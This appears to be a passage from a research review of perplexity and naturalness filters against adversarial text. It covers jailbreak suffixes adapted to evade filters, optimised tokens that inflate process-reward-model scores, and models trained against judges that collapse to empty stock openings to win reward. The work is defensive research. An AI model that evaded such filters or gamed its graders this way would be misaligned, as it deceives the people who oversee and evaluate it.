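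### People as attackers and larger panels of readers

People might write more natural adversarial text than the programs did. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave 43 people the same task in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. The participants replaced words in 170 film reviews and saw the classifier's response after each change. They were told to preserve meaning and grammar, and could not add, remove or reorder words. They fooled the classifier on 49% of the reviews.

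Separate raters then scored the sentiment and naturalness of each text from 1 to 5. Only 58% of the successful human-made texts kept their original sentiment, compared with 82–93% for four programs. Among the texts that kept it, the human-made ones scored half a point lower for naturalness than the originals, while the programs' results ranged from a loss of 0.67 to a gain of 0.16. None of the programs differed significantly from the humans in naturalness, but this comparison is weak because it includes fewer than 50 human-made texts and the margins of error were wide enough to include medium-sized differences. Still, people didn't outperform the programs, which suggests that part of the difficulty comes from having to replace single words without rephrasing the sentence around them.

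Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, recruited 378 people to judge texts that nine attack programs had produced from reviews of at most 50 words. Few earlier human evaluations had involved more than ten raters. In the main part of the questionnaire, each person read five altered and five original texts, one at a time and never two versions of the same review. For each text, they identified the sentiment, said whether the grammar was correct, rated how clear the meaning was, and decided whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it.

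The participants judged 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals to be computer-altered. They suspected 47% of the texts from even the least conspicuous program. Participants identified the intended sentiment of 72% of the altered texts, compared with 89% of the originals. For two of the programs this figure was 55%, barely better than guessing.

Participants suspected 73% of the altered texts whose grammar they thought correct, but only 45% of those where they noticed errors. They may have taken mistakes as a sign of a human author. Clarity mattered more, as they suspected 87% of the altered texts they rated least clear and 26% of those they rated clearest. A prover that writes clearly would therefore raise little suspicion, whether or not its conclusion is true.

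All three studies describe an older kind of attack, in which a program replaces a word in someone else's sentence with a synonym that fits badly. A language model that writes the whole argument can avoid such mismatches. The high detection rates are therefore weak evidence of how often people would notice a fluent false argument.

### Comparing with honest text

The question also needs rewording when language models write the honest arguments, because the correct answer to "Did a machine write this?" is then yes for both honest and dishonest provers. A more useful question is whether the adversary's text looks less natural than the honest prover's.

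Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, take this approach with altered images. They call an alteration imperceptible if people's average rating of the altered images is within a set tolerance of their rating of images from the original source. If the originals are old, low-resolution photographs, an altered image can have the same flaws and still pass. For arguments, the equivalent standard would be the honest prover's own writing, including its clumsy phrases.

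Their protocol screens participants for colour-blindness and checks that they understand the task. Each participant then rates 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), along with six attention checks. An attack passes only if the data show that the two average ratings differ by less than 0.2 points. This equivalence test is stricter than looking for a significant difference and finding none, as Mozes and colleagues did. A study with too few raters can easily miss a real difference, but under the equivalence test, having too few raters makes the attack fail.

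Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks with 346 participants, and all six failed. Altered images from the most convincing attack were rated −0.52 on average, while the real images shown with them averaged 0.59. In four of the other five experiments, real images averaged between 0.9 and 1.0, which suggests that harder-to-spot alterations made people more suspicious of all the images. A developer who adapts the protocol to arguments should therefore include honest texts in every session and set a new pass mark each time.

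Replacing the raters with a model would be much cheaper. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that a full study costs about £215, whereas GPT-4o could rate a complete set of altered images for about $5. But GPT-4o was least useful on the most convincing attack, where it gave negative ratings to only 29% of the altered images, compared with at least 88% for four of the other attacks.

### Looking honest and being honest

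Decades of research on lie detection give developers little reason to expect that a dishonest argument would feel wrong to an attentive reader. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from more than 24,000 judges who tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Later work by Timothy Levine attributes this weakness to truth bias, a tendency to assume that other people are honest. If readers of arguments did no better, a constraint that admitted whatever they judged honest would admit about half of the dishonest arguments.

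Many of those judges watched or listened to a speaker, but most arguments to a verifier are written. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) collected written arguments in German and English and tested whether deception could be detected from the text alone. The topics, such as whether camels store water or fat in their humps, came from a set of common misconceptions compiled by Lin and colleagues. In the last two of the three collections, participants chose a statement that they strongly believed, then wrote one argument for it and one for the opposite statement. They were promised a bonus for being convincing. An argument counted as deceptive if its author didn't believe the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion was true.

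This is close to the position of a prover that has to argue for an assigned answer. Across the about 2,800 arguments in the three collections, deception had no statistically significant correlation with any of the usual linguistic signs of lying, such as shorter texts, vaguer wording and fewer uses of "I". Classifiers also performed near chance, including those the researchers had trained on the arguments. The same methods did much better on an older collection of opinions about subjects such as abortion and euthanasia, but Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that the methods were picking up regularities in how those texts were gathered.

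The experiment tested classifiers and word statistics, not human readers, so it doesn't prove that people would fail too, but it suggests the wording contained little for them to notice. Even a perfect detector of insincerity would only partly help a verifier, because it would accept a sincere argument for a wrong answer.

Lies are also hard to find when most of the text is true. In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) asked 1,042 people to write a true account of an event in their lives, such as a job interview or a car accident. Each person also wrote a version with false details that would bring some advantage, then marked the lies. Lies made up about a third of the words in the false versions on average, and over a third of the lies drew on the writer's own past experience.

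The best model that Loconte and Kleinberg trained on these accounts told true ones from partly false ones 64% of the time. An older model, which had reached 79% on other kinds of deceptive text, was right only 56% of the time. The accounts that the best model classified correctly contained somewhat more lies than those it got wrong. This study also had no human judges, and it tested personal stories rather than arguments. But a prover can use far less falsehood than these writers did, as in the faulty paint solution, which needs only one wrong quotient.

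Text that is easy to read may even gain some credibility for that reason alone. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read on a white background. They judged the easily legible statements true more often than chance, but not the less legible ones. The colour of a short statement is very different from the style of an argument, and a reader who checks the reasoning has better evidence. But if clear prose has a similar effect, a constraint based on readers' impressions will allow the false arguments that those readers are most inclined to believe.

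## What perplexity filters did against jailbreaks

Perplexity filters have been tested longest against jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to do something it would normally refuse, such as explain how to commit a crime. As with arguments to verifiers, the defender hopes that any text that can mislead a trained model will also look odd.

It was reasonable to hope that perplexity filters would catch jailbreaks in 2023, when Andy Zou and colleagues published a program that finds jailbreaks automatically. The program adds a suffix to a harmful request and searches for tokens that make the target model likely to comply, ignoring fluency. Very few token strings read as language, so the suffix is nearly always gibberish. Hu, Wu and colleagues observe in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* that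 the improbable tokens also sit side by side. Their detector tests whether each token fits a small language model better than it fits a random choice of characters. It penalises switching between the two explanations, so it favours flagging unbroken stretches of tokens.

### The first filters

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated about 1,400 prompts with Zou's program and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and all scored above 200 except some that still had the program's placeholder suffix.

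Alon and Kamfonas also scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts, and some had perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks. High scores were common among single words and short phrases, especially if they contained code, mathematics, misspellings or a language other than English. A cut-off on perplexity alone would therefore reject many harmless prompts. Length helped separate the two groups, because each attack was a complete request followed by a long suffix. The researchers trained a classifier on perplexity and length together, and it caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in their test set. It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexities were like those of ordinary text.

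Jain and colleagues tested filters on five models with about 7 billion parameters each. They set the cut-off at the highest perplexity of any prompt in a standard set of harmful requests, so that none of these requests would trigger the filter without an added suffix. When attackers did not account for the defence, the plain filter, which scores the whole prompt, let through at most 1% of attacks on any model, and the windowed filter let through none.

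Jain and colleagues found that the plain filter rejected 6% of ordinary prompts on average and the windowed filter 9%. The windowed filter's rate varied widely between reference models. It was 16% with Guanaco and under 3% with ChatGLM. False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If 1 in 100 prompts is an attack, a filter that catches every attack and rejects 9% of harmless prompts would reject 10 attacks and 89 harmless prompts out of 1,000, so about nine in ten rejections would be mistakes. Such a filter can still be useful if suspicious prompts go on to further checks, as Jain and colleagues suggest.

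### Attackers who know about the filter

A filter that stops existing attacks may still fail against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Jain and colleagues tested such an attack by optimising the suffixes for low perplexity as well as compliance. With a small weight on low perplexity, the attacks almost always passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With larger weights, the suffixes were less effective than sending the harmful request without one.

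The attacker could also change the length of the suffix. At the best length Jain and colleagues tried, suffixes jailbroke the models 52% of the time on average and 32% passed the windowed filter, so at most 32% did both. They attributed the filter's resistance to the weakness of the available search programs. In image research, they would have expected an attacker to achieve both aims quickly. They left open whether someone would build a better search for text.

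The plain filter did much worse in another test. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tested whether defences work when the definition of an unsafe output is indisputable: an output was unsafe if and only if it contained the word "purple". They trained three small models to avoid the word, and all three did so on every ordinary test question. Optimised suffixes made the models produce it at least 96% of the time. A filter based on the work of Alon and Kamfonas stopped all of these attacks, but after Kim and colleagues adapted the attack to the filter, the three defended models avoided the word only 0%, 7% and 24% of the time.

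Almost all of the adapted prompts had a lower perplexity than any natural prompt in the test, because averaging over the whole prompt hid the improbable suffix. Kim and colleagues conclude that no classifier based on perplexity or length could have stopped the attack. That is slightly too strong, because a second cut-off that rejects text for being too predictable would have caught these particular prompts. But an attacker who knew about both cut-offs could presumably aim for a perplexity between them. Scoring the prompt in windows might also have exposed the suffix, but they tested only whole-prompt scores.

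### A constraint built from pairs of tokens

Boreiko and colleagues studied stronger searches. They also wanted a common standard for comparing attacks, since some papers reported fluency, others speed and others the number of queries. Perplexity under the target model could not be that standard because it changes with the target. It is also slow to compute and hard to interpret, and attackers can manipulate it, since the target is a neural network.

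Their alternative counts how often one token follows another. If $C(a)$ is the number of times token $a$ occurs in the training text and $C(a,b)$ the number of times $b$ comes directly after it, then

$$P(b \mid a) = \frac{C(a,b)}{C(a)},$$

with 1 added to the count of each pair so that no pair has zero probability. Suppose "square" occurs a million times and "feet" follows it 200,000 times. The model then gives "feet" a probability of 0.2 after "square". A token that never followed "square" gets a probability of about one in a million.

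The counts come from a trillion tokens of reference articles, books, scientific papers, code, Reddit posts and web pages. Using sequences longer than pairs made the filter worse. Natural text contains many longer sequences that never occur even in a corpus of this size, so natural text becomes harder to tell from gibberish. Anyone can also look up which pairs made a prompt suspicious. Boreiko and colleagues did this and found that successful attacks on one Llama 2 model relied heavily on pairs that never occurred in the training text.

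The cut-off of 38,276 on eight-token windows is very loose. Boreiko and colleagues split text into tokens with Llama 2's vocabulary, which has 32,000 entries, so a model that assigned every token the same probability would give any text a perplexity of 32,000. A window fails only if the pair counts make it less likely than that. The cut-off excludes blatant gibberish, but text that passes could still look very strange to a reader.

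Boreiko and colleagues compared five attack programs on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests. The attacker has the target model's weights but can send only one message and can't change the provider's safety instructions that come before it. Two of the programs, Zou's GCG and PRS, which searches by making random changes, work without regard to fluency. The other three are designed to produce readable text.

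The filter cut the success of the unadapted GCG and PRS attacks to almost zero. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted all five attacks to the perplexity constraint.

| Attack program | Aims for readable text | Average success, no constraint | Average success, adapted to the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | No | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | No | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Yes | 13% | 13% |
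| BEAST | Yes | 10% | 10% |

The constraint lowered the average success rate of PRS, the strongest attack, by seven percentage points, but PRS still succeeded far more often than the programs designed from the start to produce readable text. Its success rate fell from 82% to 63% on the smaller Llama 2 model but only from 97% to 96% on Llama 3.1. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. Boreiko and colleagues compared its judgments with human labels on 2,000 responses. It was right 92% of the time but missed 18% of the successful jailbreaks, so the true success rates may be somewhat higher.

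They also counted the arithmetic operations that each attack needed, a measure that doesn't depend on the hardware. On 50 requests to the smaller Llama 2 model, PRS needed a median of $3.4\times10^{16}$ operations without a filter and succeeded 90% of the time. With the pair-count filter, it needed $5.2\times10^{16}$ and succeeded 62% of the time. With the windowed filter of Jain and colleagues, which uses the target model's own probabilities, PRS again succeeded 62% of the time but needed $2.3\times10^{17}$ operations. On a chip that performs $10^{14}$ operations per second, these attacks would take about 6, 9 and 39 minutes.

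Boreiko and colleagues argue that the filter that costs more to beat creates a false sense of security, because researchers with a fixed budget may miss existing attacks and report that the model is robust. Jain and colleagues count a large increase in the attacker's costs as a benefit, since real attackers have budgets too. Both points seem right. At these prices, though, even the more expensive filter to beat would deter only someone who needed many jailbreaks.

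A windowed filter stopped about 80% of adaptive attacks in 2023 and failed in a later study with improved search, but better search may not be the only reason, because the two studies set very different cut-offs. Jain and colleagues' windowed filter rejected about 9% of ordinary prompts, while Boreiko and colleagues chose cut-offs that would reject about 0.1%. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the pair-count filter so that 95% of natural text passed, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on the smaller Llama 2 model. A strict filter can therefore still stop many adaptive attacks if the developer can tolerate the false alarms. The developer might have to tolerate a rate above 5%, since that figure is for a single window.

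False alarms also depend on the reference model's training text. Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests into other languages, without adding any attack, and ran them through the filter at its loose setting. It rejected 0.3% of the English requests, 29% of the German ones and 69% of the Finnish ones. The reference model's counts came from a corpus that is officially all English, but the filter rejected none of the Chinese or Korean requests, so being in a foreign language alone doesn't explain the rejections.

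### Jailbreaks that read like ordinary text

Perplexity filters were never likely to catch handwritten jailbreaks like the 23 that Alon and Kamfonas missed. Such a prompt might set up a role-play or a hypothetical scenario, and it works because of what it means. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 handwritten jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources and ran them against six open models without adapting them to any defence. A perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

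The detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, but these come from only 100 prompts, with six models and five cut-offs, so each prompt counts five times for each model. The detector also used a simpler token ratio in place of perplexity. The records include no harmless prompts or gibberish suffixes, so it's hard to tell whether the detector would have flagged anything. Pratap and colleagues say that the attacks scored at or below the level of ordinary prompts, but they give no perplexity figures for ordinary prompts. The finding is believable mainly because it agrees with that of Alon and Kamfonas, who used real perplexity scores.

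Some programs search for fluent jailbreak suffixes, which fall between gibberish and handwritten jailbreaks. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) built a test set designed to make perplexity as little help as possible. For each of six models, they combined 1,012 attacks from five programs with 1,012 harmless prompts, chosen to have the same spread of perplexities as the attacks from three of the programs that aim for fluency. As intended, the perplexity of the whole prompt then had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51. Windowed perplexity reached 0.77 to 0.91, but the best window varied from one token to fifteen depending on the model.

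Their own detector looks for a lasting change within a prompt. It follows the entropy of the model's predictions from one token to the next. The fixed instructions that come before every user's message provide a baseline, consisting of a median entropy and a typical spread around it. Let $Z_t$ be the number of spreads by which the entropy at token $t$ exceeds the median. The detector keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

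$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t).$$

The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, which Alshaalan and Rodrigues put at 43.9 for one model. A single token with entropy five spreads above the median adds only 5, and a few tokens below the median bring the total back to zero. But if a suffix keeps the entropy 0.8 spreads above the median, the total reaches 43.9 after 55 tokens.

The detectors were compared by F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The running total scored 0.77 to 0.85 across the six models, and the best windowed filter scored 0.74 to 0.83. On the smaller Llama 2 model, where the running total scored 0.82, about 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. These figures imply that it also flagged roughly a fifth of the harmless prompts. A provider could hardly block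 that share of its users' harmless messages, though everyday traffic should be easier to classify, since the harmless prompts in the test were chosen to be hard to tell apart from attacks by perplexity.

Most of the improvement came from adding up small deviations, and entropy was not essential. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept a running total of surprisal, the quantity that perplexity averages, the F1 score on the same model rose to 0.87. The model's probabilities therefore did contain evidence of the fluent suffixes, but averaging over the whole prompt had hidden it.

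Like Jain and colleagues, they think the detector could serve as a first stage. In a separate test with 17,297 prompts, 4% of them attacks, only prompts with high totals went on to a slower safety classifier. This cut the classifier's work by between a third and two-fifths with almost no loss of accuracy. But every attack they tested consists of a request followed by a suffix, so the text always changes where the suffix begins. They mention that an attacker might search for suffixes that keep the entropy steady, but they did not test such an attack.

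### From jailbreaks to arguments

A jailbreak is meant to change a model's behaviour. Its text need not assert anything false, and a suffix may have no meaning. A false argument, however, has to support a particular wrong answer and pass the verifier's check of its content.

Some attacks on learned verifiers would avoid that check. A string that makes a model accept any argument it is attached to is essentially a jailbreak, so the filter results should carry over fairly directly. A filter should be useful for stopping gibberish from attackers who don't know about it, but a cut-off on the perplexity of the whole argument is unlikely to stop those who do. Windowed filters are harder to evade, but PRS got past them with manageable effort when the cut-off was loose. A claim that a verifier with a filter is robust therefore means little unless the attacks used to test it were adapted to both the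 verifier and the filter.

Handwritten jailbreaks are a closer parallel to fluent false arguments, because both work through their meaning. The table of attack programs suggests that a naturalness constraint would hinder such attacks very little. PRS lost seven points because it had depended on strange text, whereas PAIR had not and lost nothing. The faulty paint solution doesn't depend on strange text either. The pairs of adjacent tokens in "3.25" are as ordinary as those in "2.875", so the solution would pass Boreiko and colleagues' constraint unchanged.

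A jailbreak or adversarial argument that passes the filter can still fail, because the target can refuse or reject it. Four of the six models that Pratap and colleagues tested refused all 100 jailbreaks with no defence in place. A verifier's check of the argument plays the same role as a model's safety training, but is often harder. A model can refuse a request for a weapon without being able to build one, but a verifier has to find the wrong quotient to reject the paint solution for the right reason. Some errors will be too hard for the verifier to find.

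Jailbreak defenders can also inspect the model's output, an option mostly unavailable to the developer of a verifier. Kim and colleagues point out that discarding any response that contains the word "purple" perfectly enforces the rule about it. Real harms are harder to define, but a harmful response at least contains something a classifier could look for. A verifier's output may be only the word "accept", whether the answer it accepted is right or wrong. The developer would need the correct answers to know which acceptances to discard.

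False-alarm rates for chatbot prompts are a poor guide to the rates for arguments. A chatbot receives whatever people type, including single words and pasted code. A verifier usually receives one kind of argument in a familiar format and of similar length, so honest text should vary less, and a stricter cut-off might not cause too many false alarms. Mathematical arguments may be an exception, since Alon and Kamfonas found that mathematical expressions raised the perplexity of ordinary prompts.

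A false alarm may also do less harm, because an honest prover can rewrite its argument. If the filter rejects 5% of honest arguments independently, it will reject the first two attempts on only 1 in 400 problems. But the developer can't offer second attempts only to honest provers. If each of an adversary's arguments has an independent 20% chance of getting past both the filter and the verifier, a second attempt raises its chance of success to 36%.

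## Naturalness filters in front of model judges

Developers often use a language model to grade answers, either to rank other models or to supply the reward when they train a new one. Several kinds of input get higher scores from these learned verifiers than their content deserves. A perplexity filter would often catch strings that a search program has optimised, because they tend to be improbable text. It may miss a very short stock phrase, because honest answers begin with the same words, and it is unlikely to reject a reworded answer, which is ordinary prose throughout.

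### Plain and windowed filters on translation judges

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, used their RobustJudge framework to test 15 attacks on model judges and eight defences. They had a small model write deliberately poor answers, checked the answers by hand to confirm they were poor, and counted an attack as a success if it raised the judge's score. A higher score doesn't always change a decision. In an earlier version of the paper, the strongest attack raised three judges' scores for every poor translation, but when the same judges compared a poor translation with a good one, they failed to pick the good one only 28–63% of the time.

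The comparison of defences covers machine translation in six directions.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Genuine answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | All |
| Plain perplexity filter | 28% | 43% |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 22% | 40% |
| Language model asked to detect attacks | 27% | 67% |

The perplexity filters more than halve the success rate, but mostly because they reject a large share of all answers, including genuine ones. A filter that ignored the text and rejected 57% of answers at random would accept 43% of genuine answers, as the plain filter does. If a rejected attack counts as a failure, random rejection would also cut the success rate from 60% to 26%, slightly better than the plain filter did. Random rejection at the windowed filter's rate would leave 24%, compared with the 22% that Li and colleagues measured. Both differences are small next to the variation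 between translation directions. The language model used as a detector did distinguish attacks from genuine answers to some degree, since rejecting a third of answers at random would leave a success rate of 40%.

The earlier version of the paper reports results for each attack separately. On equal numbers of attacked and genuine answers, the plain filter was right 48% of the time and the windowed filter 51%. The windowed filter caught every answer with a suffix from GCG, the gibberish-producing program from the jailbreak studies, but only 53–57% of the answers with the two most effective handwritten additions. It also flagged 60% of genuine answers. Neither filter caught any of the answers with a very long suffix, which would be expected if the padding was repetitive, because repetition lowers perplexity. Li and colleagues found that a commercial judge on Alibaba's cloud platform held up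 fairly well against standard attacks, but optimised inputs combined with long suffixes substantially inflated its scores.

The filters probably raised so many false alarms partly because the translations are in several languages. The share of genuine answers they accepted varied widely between translation directions, with a standard deviation of more than 20 percentage points. Boreiko and colleagues' filter was likewise far stricter for some languages than for others. Because the scores overlap so much, a looser cut-off would let through more attacks as well as more genuine answers. Li and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to the filters, so an informed attacker would probably succeed more often.

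### Four tests for models that grade each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution and not only the final answer. Developers use these models to choose among candidate solutions and to train other models to reason. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, propose four requirements for a robust one:

- Style invariance: rewording a solution without changing its meaning leaves the score about the same.
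- Logic sensitivity: corrupting the reasoning lowers the score sharply.
- Adversarial resistance: optimised tokens don't raise the score of a flawed solution.
- Optimisation alignment: a model trained to maximise the score gets more answers right.

They tested three open mathematics models, which turn step scores into a score for the whole solution in different ways. The two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimate the chance that the solution will succeed, so the score at the last step is used for the whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is designed to detect the first wrong step, so the solution gets its lowest step score.

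The 7-billion-parameter models were robust to changes in style. When GPT-4o rephrased solutions, reordered sentences within steps, or made the text longer or shorter, the average score changed by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The same two models did less well on logic. When Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in the question but not the solution, the score fell by 0.85 on average for Qwen and 0.45 for Skywork. When they inserted an unfounded assumption into the reasoning, it fell by 0.78 for Qwen but only 0.15 for Skywork, and even Qwen still gave many of these solutions high scores. They also paired solutions with unrelated questions, which should have been easy to spot. The main text describes Skywork as reliably catching the mismatch and Qwen as mostly missing it, but the averages in the appendix show a larger fall for Qwen, so it is unclear which model is better at this.

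These corrupted solutions are about as fluent as the originals, so a filter that scores the solution alone is unlikely to reject them. It should be more useful against optimised tokens. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, the mathematics competition. With the smaller Skywork model, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised the average score of eight flawed solutions from AIME 2025 from 0.31 to 0.92. On this second set, the larger Skywork model's score rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell slightly. Eight solutions is a small test, but the smallest model was clearly vulnerable. The tokens were mostly connecting words and formatting marks, and Tiwari and colleagues don't consider the result natural text. A windowed filter would probably flag 100 such tokens in a row, unless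 the attacker included perplexity in the search.

In the last test, which involved no deliberate attack, Tiwari and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME 2024 problems, with the process reward model's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never rose above about 4%. The rise in reward is worrying because accuracy stayed so low, although low accuracy is no surprise for a model of that size on such hard problems.

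To measure how much of the gain came from wording, they rephrased the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems. The average score was 0.25 before training and 0.64 after, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.47. So 0.17 of the 0.39 gain, or 43%, depended on wording. The rest survived rephrasing, but given the accuracy during training, it probably didn't come from better mathematics either. On ordinary solutions, rephrasing had lowered the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02. The two results come from models of different sizes, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a reward model can pass a test for style sensitivity on ordinary text and still reward style once a prover has trained against it.

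In training against Qwen, by contrast, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero within 100 steps, because the model answered every problem with the same stock sentence announcing a step-by-step solution. That sentence contains no wrong step, so its lowest step score was perfect.

### Answers with almost nothing in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, observed the same collapse with a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, that should have been much harder to fool. It received the question, the response and a correct reference answer, and only had to check whether the response matched the reference. During training, the responses shrank to stock openings of fewer than 30 tokens with no solution after them, and the judge kept accepting them.

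Zhao and colleagues then tested ten near-empty responses on a range of judges. The responses were a blank space, single punctuation marks, and phrases in four languages that normally introduce a solution. The questions came from three sets of mathematics problems and two broader collections. None of the responses contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive.

| Judge | Average false acceptance | Worst response and question set |
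|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 31% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12% | 58% |
| GPT-o1 | 6% | 37% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The successors to the general-purpose judges in the table may do better. Size alone didn't help, though, since Qwen2.5-72B was fooled about five times as often as the 7-billion-parameter version. Asking for reasoning and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the rate at which the larger model was fooled from 67% to 51%, but raised the smaller model's rate from 13% to 40%.

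Removing the question from the prompt made a much bigger difference on mathematics. With only the response and the reference to compare, Qwen2.5-72B's average false acceptance rate on grade-school problems fell from 88% to zero. Perhaps a judge that has the question works out the answer itself, finds that it agrees with the reference and replies yes, largely ignoring the response. But on one of the broader collections the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, and some answers to questions of that kind can't be graded without seeing the question.

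The last two judges in the table, both built on Qwen2.5-7B, show the effect of retraining. Other researchers had trained Multi-sub RM on 160,000 graded responses. For Master-RM-7B, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples of responses to reject. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, which usually restates the task, and labelled it wrong. They checked that none of the ten test responses appeared among these examples.

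Most of the drop in the average rate came before that step. Ordinary training on graded responses had already reduced it from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the 20,000 extra examples reduced it to 0.1%. The extra examples mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The retrained judge also remained good at ordinary grading. It agreed with human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM, on a scale that corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. This is a narrow form of adversarial training, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that it protects against a detailed wrong solution.

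A perplexity threshold does not reliably exclude these responses. Suppose a stock opening has seven tokens, and the reference model, given the problem, assigns a probability of 0.2 to the first and 0.9 to each of the others. The whole opening then has a probability of about 0.106, which gives a perplexity of about 1.4. Any upper limit that honest arguments can meet would also let this opening through.

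The response is unusual because it stops there. Perplexity formulas often leave out the decision to stop, but a developer could include it by scoring the marker that ends the text. If the reference model gives that marker a probability of 1 in 10,000 after the opening, the perplexity over eight tokens rises to about 4.2. That is still below the 4.5 of the honest 200-token argument in the earlier invented example, because one very improbable token among eight doesn't raise the average enough.

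A filter could instead reject a lone punctuation mark. If only one solution in 10,000 begins with a colon, a one-token response consisting of a colon has a perplexity of 10,000. In Li and colleagues' earlier results, the filters flagged every empty answer. So a threshold may reject one near-empty response and pass another, although neither addresses the problem. Setting a minimum perplexity as well might catch the stock phrase, but honest seven-token arguments are too rare to calibrate it.

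Requiring specific content deals with all of these responses directly. In the paint problem, the developer could require an argument to state an amount in dollars and include at least one calculation that uses the given areas. A program can check this without a language model, and nearly every honest solution would pass. A near-empty response would fail because it lacks the required parts, however probable its words are. So would the stock sentence that received a perfect score from Qwen's process reward model.

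A limit on the prover's whole distribution could also work. If the reference model describes the honest prover well, then about once in 94,000 attempts that prover would write the seven-token opening and stop. A prover that always gave this response would have a density ratio of about 94,000 on it.

Neither rule makes the judge better at checking content. The faulty paint solution gives an amount in dollars and uses all the areas, so it would meet the content requirement.

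### Rewording

An answer can also score higher without becoming strange or empty. In a 2026 experiment, model reviewers gave papers higher scores after they were paraphrased without changing their meaning. A paraphrased paper need not contain false claims, so an honest author could benefit too, but the score then depends partly on the paper's wording and not only on the work.

A fluency filter may even do worse than guessing. In a 2026 test on a collection of financial documents, adversarial documents scored as more fluent than genuine ones, and fluency had an AUROC of 0.197 as a detector, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Reversing the rule would do better on that collection, but an attacker could respond by writing less fluently.

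### Judges' preference for predictable text

Judges may reward fluent wording partly because they rate predictable text more highly. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, came to this idea while studying why models favour their own answers. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

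Nobody had told the judge which answer was its own, so Wataoka and colleagues tested whether familiarity could explain its preference for that answer. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity under the judging model, then compared how often the judge and the human raters chose the first answer in each group. Most of the judges tended to choose the answer with lower perplexity. Human raters did too, but the tendency was stronger in four of the six original judges and in the Llama models that the researchers added later.

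For most judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own. The models also gave their own answers lower perplexity on average, so a preference for predictable text would look like a preference for their own answers. But Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they couldn't test this explanation on the judge with the strongest bias. Their data don't show that low perplexity causes the higher rating, either. For instance, longer answers might have lower perplexity per token and also appeal more to a judge.

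Later work gives perplexity a smaller role. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models choose between answers in different languages to translated multiple-choice questions. For one judge, M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between its preference for an answer and that answer's relative log-perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9–16% of the variation. Even at the same difference in perplexity, the judge favoured an English answer more when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English. The test used short answers in mixed languages, so the relationship could be stronger or weaker for long arguments in one language.

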